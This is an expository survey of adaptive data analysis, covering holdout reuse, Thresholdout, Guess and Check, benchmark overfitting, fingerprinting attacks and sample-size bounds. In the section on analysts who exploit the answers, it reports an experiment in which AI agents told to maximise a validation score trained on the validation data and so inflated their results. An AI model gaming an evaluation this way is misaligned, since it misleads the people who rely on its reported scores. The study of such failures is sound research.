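To test Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues simulated data without any signal. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 points. Each point had 10,000 attributes drawn from a standard normal distribution and a label of +1 or −1 decided by a coin flip, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on fresh data.

The simulated analyst followed a common and fairly careful routine. It measured each attribute's correlation with the label on the training and holdout sets, and kept the attribute only if the two correlations had the same sign and were both at least 1/√n in magnitude, which is one standard deviation of chance variation. It then selected the k remaining attributes with the largest training correlations in magnitude, flipped the signs of the negatively correlated ones, and classified each point by the sign of the sum.

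With an ordinary holdout and k = 500, this classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout. The agreement between the two scores would normally reassure an analyst. A short calculation shows where the 63% comes from:

- About 5% of attributes, or 500, pass both tests by chance.
- Their correlations on the holdout average 1.53 standard deviations, or 0.0153.
- For a random holdout point, the sum of 500 such attributes leans towards the correct label by 500 · 0.0153 = 7.6, with a standard deviation of √500 = 22.4. It has the correct sign with probability Φ(7.6/22.4), which is 63%.

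Cross-validation and the bootstrap would not have helped, because they too would have used the same data to select the attributes and score the final classifier.

When Thresholdout replaced the ordinary holdout, the analyst no longer overfitted the holdout, and the reported accuracy was valid to within the threshold of 0.04. The difference between an attribute's training and holdout correlations has a standard deviation of 0.014, so without the added noise it would exceed 0.04 for only about 47 of the 10,000 attributes. For nearly all the others, Thresholdout returned the training correlation, so the analyst's second test removed nothing and the selection hardly depended on the holdout.

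In a second simulation, 20 attributes carried a weak signal, each shifted by 0.06 in the direction of the label. A classifier that summed only those 20 attributes would be right about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so the protection did not hide real patterns.

The results are averages over 100 runs. They do not test the theorem itself, because the simulations used Gaussian noise instead of Laplace noise and parameters lower than the proof requires. The simulations also involved a single analyst with one adaptive step.

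### Guess and Check

Rogers and colleagues also found that errors were far smaller than the proved bound allows, even under their best attack on Thresholdout with 5,000 data points. The gap widened as the number of queries grew. Their method, Guess and Check, uses a holdout to test whether the errors are smaller than the worst case, and gives the analyst a tighter error bound when they are.

The method divides the sample at random into a guess set and a holdout. Any mechanism may use the guess set to propose an answer a and a margin h, which together claim that the population average lies within h of a. The Gaussian mechanism can supply the answer, for example, and a margin much smaller than its proved bound. For each query, Guess and Check then does the following:

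1. Compute the query's average on the holdout, and a tolerance t such that this average is within t of the population average with high probability.
2. If a is within h − t of the holdout average, release a and h. The population average is then within (h − t) + t = h of a, as claimed.
3. Otherwise the check has failed. Release the holdout average instead, rounded to the coarsest grid for which the margin h still holds.

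The guarantee holds however the guess was made, because only the check has to be valid. Thresholdout in effect takes the training average as the guess every time and uses one fixed threshold for the whole analysis.

The tolerance t depends on the number of possible transcripts of the earlier checks. If f of the first i − 1 checks failed, there are "i − 1 choose f" possible sets of positions for the failures, and each failure released one of a limited number of rounded values. A union bound over these transcripts keeps t valid for adaptive queries. Each failure multiplies the number of transcripts by a large factor, while a passed check barely increases it.

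Suppose the holdout has 10,000 points and all margins must hold simultaneously with 95% probability. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 0.034 at the 10,000th query if every check has passed, and 0.060 after four failures, each with an answer rounded to a multiple of 0.05. If the 10,000 queries were fixed in advance, the margin would be 0.025. Later guesses therefore need wider margins to pass after a failure, but the operator doesn't have to set a budget beforehand, and the method can continue until the margins are too wide to be useful.

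Rogers and colleagues tested Guess and Check with up to 40,000 queries in 20 independent runs. Most queries were random and did not depend on earlier answers. Only those whose number was a perfect square, about 200 in 40,000, were adaptive and designed to overfit. With Gaussian guesses, Guess and Check answered roughly 100 times as many queries as the best worst-case bound for the Gaussian mechanism allowed. It also beat two simple baselines, data splitting and rounded answers, once the sample size reached 2,000.

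With 8,000 or more data points, guesses from Thresholdout allowed close to 100 times as many queries as Gaussian guesses did, though the number varied more between runs. A tolerance that accounts for a query's variance gave a gain of almost the same size when every query had a population average of 0.9. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.5% made hardly any difference, although it greatly weakens the mutual-information bound.

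In another test, with 30,000 data points, the guesser started with a margin of 0.06 and multiplied it by 1.4 after each failure, up to a limit of 0.17. Of 40,000 checks, 4 failed. The guaranteed margin was almost always within a factor of two of the largest error that had occurred.

Rogers and colleagues measured these gains after tuning each mechanism's settings for this particular series of queries, in which hard queries become rarer with time. An analyst who attacked at every step would cause repeated failures and soon exhaust the holdout. The practical value of both Thresholdout and Guess and Check therefore depends on how often real analysts overfit.

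### Overfitting on reused test sets

Machine learning has the most data on this question because thousands of people have scored models on the same public test sets. In a competition on the website Kaggle, entrants see their scores on the public part of the test set. Their scores on the private part, which are hidden until the end, decide the winner. The difference between the two scores estimates how far the entrants overfitted the public part.

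In the 120 competitions that *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covered, overfitting typically changed classification accuracy by less than one percentage point, even among the best submissions, where it should be worst. The largest effects came from unusual competitions. One had a public test set of only 90 points, and another had 4,000 points from just seven people.

One of the most popular competitions, on predicting insurance purchases, was far from the worst case. Entrants made 24,532 submissions against 59,657 public test points, and the top tenth of submissions scored about one point too high. With that many queries, the vote on coin flips would overestimate the score on random labels by about 20 points. But the submissions came from many competing teams, while the attack assumes one analyst who sees every score.

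The effect was small but probably real. Large differences between public and private scores were more common than a random split of the test points alone would produce, and they were most common among the top submissions. This comparison treats each submission as if it had its own random split, so it isn't conclusive.

Researchers have also built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by collecting new images in the original way. Accuracy on the new images fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) attributes the drop mainly to a difference between the old and new images, not to adaptive overfitting. Models that were better on the old images were generally better on the new ones too, which would be unlikely if their lead had come from chance features of the old test set.

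There are exceptions. In a 2014 Kaggle contest to detect Higgs bosons, the team in first place on the public ranking had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team fell to eighth when the private scores came out. The team's score curve had a sharp peak on the public data but not on the private data. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle competitions, also reports that some submissions had overfitted the public part, and therefore scores agents against the private ranking. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of the site, identifies the competitions with the largest average differences between public and private scores.

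### Measurements from 2026

Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect under controlled conditions in October 2026. They trained 36,000 models on five tasks, including CIFAR-10 and three language tasks. In each run they drew 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and trained one model with each. They then compared choosing the best model by its score on a validation set with choosing it by its score on the test set.

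Choosing on the test set always helped on average, but not by much. The table gives the range over eight model designs for three of the tasks.

| Task | Gain in test accuracy | Runs with no gain |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.08–0.18 points | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (simple signals) | 0.7–1.6 points | 41% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1.0–1.6 points | 13% |

On the two image tasks, the gain was about half the usual variation between runs. When there was no gain, both methods had almost always picked the same model. The ranking of the eight designs stayed the same on three tasks, and on each of the other two, only two adjacent designs swapped places.

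Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they report it openly. Their experiment supports this only for modest random searches. None of the 30 combinations depended on an earlier score, so the search amounts to 30 queries fixed in advance, followed by one choice. The union bound covers that case without noise. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that random search makes little use of feedback, and that they measured only one search, whereas a public benchmark accumulates choices from many groups over years.

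In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) studied a search that does respond to scores. AI agents worked to improve models on eight datasets, for several hundred rounds on some, and saw a validation score after each attempt. The models' scores on a separate holdout rose in step with their validation scores, and no overfitting appeared on any dataset.

In a second experiment, the agents learned only whether each new model beat the best one so far, and they did as well as or slightly better than with scores. Because each answer is a single bit, at most 50 queries with at most 7 improvements can produce at most about 14 million patterns of answers. With 5,000 validation points, a union bound over these patterns guarantees that the last model's measured accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy, without any added noise.

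### Why ordinary reuse does so little harm

The oldest proposed explanation concerns how people react to scores. *The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, proposed a leaderboard that publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. With a margin of 0.01, this can happen at most 100 times, which limits the number of possible score histories, so the required test set grows only like log k. When Blum and Hardt ran 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest through the Ladder, the rankings were very close to the official ones. They suggest that researchers who respond mainly to convincing improvements are in effect simulating the Ladder.

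Analysts may also have limited memories. The vote on coin flips works because the last query gives equal weight to a thousand earlier answers. People tend to give recent results more weight, or to stay close to their first idea. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019), by Tijana Zrnic and Moritz Hardt, models the analyst's knowledge as a dynamical system, a state that each new answer updates by a fixed but unknown rule. Restricting that rule gives error bounds that range smoothly from queries fixed in advance to fully adaptive ones. The restrictions also cover gradient descent in various settings, which may be why it overfits less than its thousands of adaptive steps would suggest. Rogers and colleagues object that a mechanism's operator can rarely verify that an analyst has such a property. Guess and Check would still benefit from a forgetful analyst, who would cause few failures.

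Another explanation, from Horia Mania and colleagues, is that competing models are very similar. If two classifiers are right or wrong together on 95% of test points, the difference between their scores depends only on the other 5%. With 10,000 test points, the standard deviation of that difference is then at most 0.0022, compared with 0.0071 for two unrelated classifiers that are each right half the time. An analyst comparing similar models therefore has fewer chance differences to select from. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt showed that attacks are also weaker on tasks with many classes, such as ImageNet.

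Bertran and colleagues propose that successful strategies are short. In their test, one agent summarised another's strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a fresh agent followed the summary without access to the validation data. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original validation result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A summary that short can hold little information about the quirks of a particular validation set. This supports the proposal for these agents, though the formal guarantee covers only the model built from the summary.

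### Analysts who exploit the answers

All these explanations describe habits of analysts or features of their models, and either can change. In a further experiment, Bertran and colleagues changed the agents' habits by giving them direct access to the validation data and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. For several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added errors to its labels, which rewards memorisation. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the holdout result, usually because the agents had trained on the validation data. Fresh agents working from a 128-token summary could not reproduce these gains. Testing for this failure identified all 38 cases and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

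In this experiment, the same agents that looked harmless under neutral instructions overfitted badly once their instructions and access changed. The experiment doesn't measure adaptive overfitting in the strict sense, because an analyst who sees only answers to queries cannot train on the hidden points.

Richer feedback can create a similar risk without exposing any data. Many recent benchmarks score language models on several tasks, and users weight the tasks differently. Suppose three models have error rates of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two tasks. The first model is best for a user who cares only about the first task, the second for one who weights both equally, and the third for one who cares only about the second task. Each model sets a record under some weighting, so a leaderboard that reports only records still reveals information about all three.

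Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, proved that this removes the Ladder's advantage. For a fixed number of tasks, the required test set size still grows like log k. But it rises exponentially with the number of tasks, and once there are on the order of log k tasks, it must grow like √k, as it must for an analyst who sees an answer to every query.

They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten tasks each. The attacker takes two models and submits thousands of random rules, each of which assigns every question to one of the models. Some rules score well by luck. The final submission follows the majority vote of the rules that appeared to do well, as in the coin-flip example. A "false winner" is a final submission that ranks first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. The table compares feedback that reveals only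 new records in the overall score with feedback that reveals the task scores of every submission that no earlier one dominates. One submission dominates another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one.

| Benchmark | False winners, overall records only | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 1% | 99% |
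| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61% | 100% |

The final submission did not rank first on the held-out questions in any of the 250 trials per benchmark. The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others. A program can easily make that many, but a developer working by hand normally makes far fewer. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

Their proposed defence, Frontier Ladder, also uses the sparse vector technique. A noisy test checks whether each submission would clearly improve the best score under any permitted weighting. The mechanism records the submission's task scores, with Gaussian noise added, only if it passes this test. The privacy loss depends on the number of such improvements, so with few tasks a moderate test set can support very many submissions.

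## How many queries any method can answer, and whether randomness is needed

For a fixed accuracy, a mechanism that adds noise can answer on the order of n² adaptive queries. Without further assumptions, no mechanism can answer many more. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no computationally efficient mechanism can answer more than about n³ adaptive queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to the order of n². Both papers construct an analyst who works out from the answers which data points are in the mechanism's dataset.

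### Recovering the sample by fingerprinting

The attack comes from a method for tracing pirated films. A company can hide a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy. Pirates who pool their copies can mix the parts that differ, but they cannot find a mark that all their copies share. A fingerprinting code chooses the marks so that any mixed copy still identifies at least one of the pirates.

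In the attack on a mechanism, the customers are the N possible data points, the pirates are the n points in the sample, and each query is one mark. The population is uniform over the N points, and N is much larger than n. Suppose for now that the mechanism sees a query's values only at its own sample points. A simplified round of the attack goes as follows:

1. The analyst draws a number p between 0 and 1 with density 1/(π√(p(1 − p))), which favours values near the two ends.
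2. The analyst builds a query that independently gives each of the N points the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.
3. The mechanism returns an answer a between 0 and 1.
4. The analyst adds (2a − 1)·w to a running score for each point, where w is √((1 − p)/p) if the point's value was 1 and −√(p/(1 − p)) if it was 0.

The weight w has mean 0 and variance 1. The mechanism has no information about the value of a point outside its sample, so that point's score is a random walk with standard deviation at most √k after k rounds.

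The scores of the sample points must drift upwards. Let g(p) be the mechanism's expected answer for a given p. Differentiating the probability of each pattern of sample values with respect to p shows that the sample points together gain 2√(p(1 − p))·g′(p) on average. Averaging over the density of p cancels the square root and leaves

(2/π)·(g(1) − g(0)).

An accurate mechanism must answer about 1 when p = 1, because every point then has the value 1, and about 0 when p = 0. Together, the sample points therefore gain about 2/π, or 0.64, per round, however the mechanism answers when p is between 0 and 1.

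Over k rounds, an average sample point's score rises by 0.64·k/n, while chance alone gives a score a standard deviation of about √k. The rise reaches four standard deviations at roughly k = 40n², which is why the limit is of order n².

A mechanism could hide some sample points by making its answers depend more on others. Hardt and Ullman's code identifies one point with about n² queries and then starts again without it, so finding nearly all n points takes about n³ queries. Steinke and Ullman instead keep a running score for every point and drop a point from later queries once its score passes a threshold. The combined score of the remaining sample points still rises by 0.64 per round, so order n² queries are enough to identify them all. The mechanism then receives no information about the query and cannot distinguish one that equals 1 everywhere from one that equals 0 everywhere.

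At least three quarters of the queries in the full version of Steinke and Ullman's paper have the same value at every point. A mechanism can't distinguish these from ordinary queries that happen to have a single value across its sample, so it can't confine its errors to the informative ones. The attack succeeds even if the mechanism is accurate on only slightly more than half of the queries.

The attack also shows a sharp threshold for privacy at about n² queries. Up to that point, a mechanism can be accurate and differentially private, but beyond it, any efficient mechanism that stays accurate reveals nearly its whole sample. Allouah and Duchi derive their limits on reusable benchmarks from the same theorem.

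### Why the analyst encrypts the queries

Cohen and colleagues call a mechanism natural if its answers depend only on the query's values at the sample points. The Laplace and Gaussian mechanisms and Blanc's subsampling are all natural, so the attack applies to them directly. But a query is a function, and a mechanism that isn't natural could evaluate it at points outside the sample. A fingerprinting query equals 1 on a fraction p of all N points, so such a mechanism could estimate the population average without using its sample.

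To prevent this, the analyst chooses a population in which each data point is a pair (j, s_j), where s_j is a secret key. For each query, the analyst encrypts the value at each point j with s_j and sends the full list of encrypted values. Evaluating the query at a data point means decrypting one entry with that point's key. The mechanism has only the keys in its sample, so it must behave like a natural mechanism.

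Such encryption exists if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most cryptography already relies on this assumption. The result applies only to efficient mechanisms, because one with unlimited computing power could break the encryption. Against an unlimited mechanism, the analyst needs keys long enough to use each part only once, so each data point must contain on the order of n² bits. Hardt and Ullman point out that some real datasets have far more attributes than data points. Genome studies often have hundreds of patients and millions of positions per genome.

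The constants in these results are large. With Steinke and Ullman's explicit parameters, the attack takes about 4 million times n² queries if it may falsely accuse one in a thousand of the points outside the sample. For a million data points, that is 4 × 10¹⁸ queries, while the best guarantee for Gaussian noise covers about 23,000 queries with an error of 0.1. The theorem shows how the limit grows with n, but it is little help in estimating how many queries a particular dataset can support.

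### How the limit depends on the accuracy

Gaussian noise needs a sample of order √k/α². The fingerprinting attacks show only that √k/α is necessary, and even a single query requires 1/α². For small α, this left a large gap between the known upper and lower bounds on the sample size.

In *The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization*, Nissim, Smith and colleagues (2018) showed that closing the gap by reducing the number of data points needed would take a new kind of mechanism. The existing guarantees all relied on post hoc generalisation, meaning that nobody can use the transcript to find a query whose sample average is far from its population average. Nissim and colleagues proved that an accurate mechanism with this property needs √k/α² points, up to logarithmic factors. They also found that about log n algorithms can each satisfy the property almost perfectly, yet their joint output can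 reveal a query with nearly the largest possible error. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its guarantee weakens in a controlled way as algorithms are combined.

A better mechanism therefore has to give correct answers even when the sample averages are wrong. Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, cite one by Xin Lyu that needs about √k/α + 1/α⁴ points. In November 2026, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, reduced this to

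√k/α + 1/α²,

up to logarithmic factors. This matches the lower bounds, and the proof has passed the proof checker Lean. The table compares the two sample sizes for 10,000 queries, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Permitted error α | Gaussian noise, √k/α² | New mechanism, √k/α + 1/α² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.001 | 100,000,000 | 1,100,000 |

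Answering up to about 1/α² adaptive queries takes the same sample size as answering one query, apart from logarithmic factors.

The Gaussian mechanism needs a total ε of about α because its answers follow the sample averages, which can overfit by about ε. The new mechanism lets ε be nearly constant, so it can add much less noise, and removes the resulting bias by reweighting the sample points. For example, if the transcript makes a data point twice as likely to be in the sample as in the population, giving it half the usual weight would cancel the bias. Gribelyuk and colleagues prove that, with high probability, one set of nearly equal weights corrects all k queries at once.

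The mechanism cannot compute these ideal weights because they depend on the unknown population, but it can approximate them well enough by correcting its errors. One block of the sample answers each query with a weighted average, and a second block checks the answer with the sparse vector technique. When the check fails, the mechanism shifts weight towards the points with higher or lower query values, as needed. The weights start out equal, which is close to the ideal weights because those are nearly equal, and every correction moves them measurably closer. This limits the number of corrections to about ε²/α².

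A single checking block would have to stay accurate through about 1/α² corrections, which takes 1/α³ points. Gribelyuk and colleagues need fewer points because they let the checking block learn too, with another block to check it, and so on through about log(1/α) blocks. Each block has half the privacy budget of the one before and takes part in a quarter as many corrections. The required block size is proportional to the square root of the number of corrections, then divided by the budget, so it stays the same from block to block. Each block needs only about 1/α² points, and the first needs a further √k/α to release the k answers.

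The theorem does not specify the constants or the power of the logarithm, so an analyst cannot yet use it to choose a sample size. Gaussian noise requires an asymptotically larger sample, but its bounds include the constants needed to calculate that size.

### Small domains and known populations

The argument for the n² limit uses encryption, so it requires a set X of possible data points large enough to contain the keys. If X is small enough to list, a mechanism can answer far more than n² queries. Private multiplicative weights, which Moritz Hardt and Guy Rothblum introduced in 2010, does this by maintaining an estimate of how the whole population is distributed over X.

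1. Start with equal weight on every possible data point.
2. For each query, compute its average under the current weights and compare this with the sample average, using a noisy threshold.
3. If the two are close, report the average under the weights.
4. Otherwise, report the sample average with noise. Then multiply the weight of each data point by a factor that depends on its query value, so that the guess moves towards the noisy answer.

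The relative entropy between the sample and the initial guess is at most ln|X|, and each update reduces it by order α². There can therefore be at most about ln|X|/α² updates, however many queries the analyst asks. Only updates use much privacy budget, so the required sample size, according to Bassily and colleagues, is of order

√(log|X|) · log k / α³,

up to further logarithmic factors. For a fixed accuracy, k can grow exponentially with n/√(log|X|).

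The drawback is running time, because the mechanism updates a weight for every possible data point. With 30 yes-or-no attributes, there are about a billion weights, which a computer can update. With 100 attributes there are about 10³⁰, which is too many to update, even though √(ln|X|) rises only from 4.6 to 8.3. The encryption attack implies that no efficient mechanism can avoid this problem for every population.

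In *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, Lyu and Talwar (2024) proved that the sample size above is optimal, up to a factor of log(1/α), for mechanisms that are accurate on both the sample and the population. Their attack needs only about log|X| rounds of adaptivity. For mechanisms that are accurate only on the population, their lower bound has α² in place of α³, and they left open whether such mechanisms can use fewer samples. Gribelyuk and colleagues showed that they can, combining their mechanism with private multiplicative weights to reach the smaller bound, up to logarithms. Requiring accuracy on the sample as well therefore increases the necessary sample size by a factor of about 1/α.

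A mechanism can also run fast and use little data if it has rough information about the population. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) assumes that the mechanism can draw from a known prior distribution and that no data point is more than 1/λ times as likely in the population as in the prior. This condition holds when the data come from a known population through an unknown filter that keeps at least a fraction λ of it. It also holds for a simulation in which the distribution of the inputs is known but the rule that assigns their yes-or-no labels is not. In that case λ is 1/2, because a prior that assigns each label by coin flip gives the correct label half the time.

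Huh's mechanism resembles private multiplicative weights, but it stores a short list of the queries that exposed errors instead of a weight for every possible data point. It estimates each answer from this list and fresh draws from the prior. The list has at most about 1/(λα²) entries, so few update histories are possible, and a union bound over them shows that the mechanism doesn't overfit, even without differential privacy. The sample size is of order log(k/α)/(λα⁴), plus a term for the failure probability, and the running time is polynomial.

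This is consistent with the encryption attack, in which the population is extremely concentrated. If each data point contains a 128-bit key unknown to the mechanism, a prior that treats all keys as equally likely gives λ = 2⁻¹²⁸, and the required sample size becomes enormous. Even for moderate λ, the factor 1/α⁴ makes the required sample large, so the method is most useful for very long series of queries at modest accuracy.

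### The halving attack on mechanisms without randomness

Rounded sample averages can safely answer about n adaptive queries without randomness, up to logarithmic factors. All the methods above that reach n² queries for arbitrary populations use randomness, either as noise or in choosing a subsample. Cohen and colleagues proved that reaching n² queries requires randomness if the analyst has unlimited computing power, because such an analyst can force any deterministic mechanism into an error above 0.1 within about n log n queries.

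The attack is easiest to follow for a natural mechanism. The population is uniform over N = 20n numbered points. The analyst lists every possible sample of n points and can calculate the mechanism's answer on each one, because the mechanism has no randomness. The analyst then looks for a query that splits the list.

1. Consider the threshold queries q₀, q₁, …, q_N, where q_j equals 1 on points 1 to j and 0 on the rest.
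2. The population average of q₀ is 0, so nearly all candidate samples must lead to an answer near 0. For q_N, nearly all must lead to an answer near 1. If many do not, one of these two queries already splits the list or exposes an error.
3. Going from one threshold query to the next changes the value of a single point. A natural mechanism gives the same answer to both unless its sample contains that point. At the start, at most one candidate in 20 contains any given point, so few answers change at each step.
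4. Somewhere between q₀ and q_N there must therefore be a query for which about half of the candidates lead to an answer above 0.5 and the rest do not. The analyst asks this query.
5. Whatever the mechanism answers, the analyst removes all candidates that would have led to a different answer, then repeats the search with the remaining ones.

After some rounds, certain points may appear in most of the remaining candidates, and changing their values could alter many answers. The analyst therefore fixes the query's value at 1 on every point that at least 80% of the candidates contain. Each candidate has n points, so at most 1.25n points can be this common. They make up at most about 6% of the population and barely affect the search.

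In the proof, each accurate answer eliminates at least a tenth of the candidate samples. For n = 1,000, about 94,000 queries reduce the initial 20,000¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates to one, which is fewer than n² = 1,000,000 queries. The analyst then knows the sample and sets every threshold query to 1 on all of it. Because the sample values are all 1 for every query while the population averages range from 0.05 to 1, the mechanism must answer at least one query wrongly.

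**Mechanisms with a few random bits** fail in a similar way. If the mechanism uses b random bits, the analyst lists every combination of a sample and a string of b bits. This multiplies the number of candidates by 2ᵇ, which adds only about b queries to the attack. The mechanism can therefore answer at most about n log n + b queries, so answering n² queries takes close to n² random bits. Known mechanisms, including Blanc's, need about that many.

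The analyst has to tailor this attack to the mechanism, whereas the fingerprinting attack works against every mechanism. Cohen and colleagues explain why no single version of this attack can defeat all deterministic mechanisms. Any randomised mechanism becomes deterministic once its random bits are fixed, so such an attack would defeat randomised mechanisms just as quickly, which is impossible because they can answer about n² queries.

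### Extending the attack to all deterministic mechanisms

Encrypting the queries is not enough to extend the halving attack to mechanisms that are not natural. A deterministic mechanism could use the encrypted values as a source of randomness. Changing the query at one point outside the sample changes its encrypted value, which could change the answer unpredictably and would then make Step 3 of the attack fail.

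Cohen and colleagues disguise the queries differently. Each of the 20n points corresponds to a row of M entries, and only one entry, in a hidden random position, belongs to the population. The analyst writes the query's real values in the hidden positions and fills the rest of the table with random bits. If M is large enough, the mechanism's answers can depend only slightly on a typical entry. The analyst can therefore choose the random bits for neighbouring threshold queries together, so that changing the real value at one point almost never moves an answer across 0.5 on a candidate sample that lacks that point. The halving attack needs only this property, but the disguise requires an enormous domain, with data points about n² log n bits long.

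Cohen and colleagues obtained this proof with ChatGPT, then edited and verified it. Their earlier version, from July 2026, covered general mechanisms only when both sides could use a shared random function or the domain was far larger still.

The result matters little in practice because no real analyst can list 20,000¹⁰⁰⁰ samples. Against an analyst with limited computing power, a deterministic mechanism can extract a few random bits from its own sample and stretch them with a cryptographic pseudorandom generator. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if secure generators exist, such a mechanism can again answer about n² queries. Pseudorandom noise is therefore adequate in principle, as long as the generator is cryptographically secure and the analyst cannot learn its seed.

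### Correlated data

Rapoport and colleagues proved a limit of about n queries for correlated data, and it holds whether or not the mechanism uses randomness. Without their restriction to queries that would be safe if fixed in advance, it can be impossible for any mechanism to estimate even one average, for example when a single coin flip makes the whole sample either all 0s or all 1s.

This matters for repeated measurements of the same patients or images from a few cameras, where the n² rule could greatly overstate the number of safe queries. Aryeh Kontorovich and colleagues offer a less drastic alternative, in which they measure how strong the correlation is and adjust the guarantees for stable mechanisms to match.

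### Whether the attackers are too artificial

In the fingerprinting attack, the analyst knows the population and has planted secret keys in it. The attack might seem irrelevant to real research, since someone who knows the population has no reason to ask about it. Kobbi Nissim, Uri Stemmer and Eliad Tsfadia answered this objection in 2023 with what they call a balanced model, in which one party chooses the population and a separate analyst, who knows no more about it than the mechanism does, chooses the queries. Cohen and colleagues report that answering more than about n² queries is still hard in this model. The attack still works because public-key encryption lets the analyst encrypt a value for a data point without knowing that point's secret key.

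The quadratic limit also appears in a related problem without any cryptography. Cohen and Stemmer study systems that compress long vectors into m numbers with a fixed, hidden matrix and then estimate the vectors' lengths. Known defences can answer about m² adaptive queries at constant accuracy. Their attacker does not know the matrix and sends only simple signals mixed with Gaussian noise, but can force many errors with about m² log m queries, even if the system has access to the attack and every past query. However, the attacker is deliberately searching for errors.

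Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, argue that adaptivity can be harmful even when it is not deliberate. An optimisation program may call the same randomised subroutine at every step, and users of a recommendation system react to what it shows them. In both cases, later inputs depend on the algorithm's earlier random choices, and this dependence can invalidate its guarantees. These examples are a good reason to protect algorithms against feedback, though the mild overfitting found on reused test sets suggests that ordinary feedback is usually less damaging than a fingerprinting attack.

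A more practical reason to doubt that the limit affects a given project is that the attacks need many rounds, because the analyst must keep adjusting the queries to what earlier answers revealed. With few rounds, using a separate part of the data for each round avoids the limit. For a two-round analysis of a million data points, this guarantees an error of at most 0.01 for up to 10²⁰ queries, which is 100 million times n².
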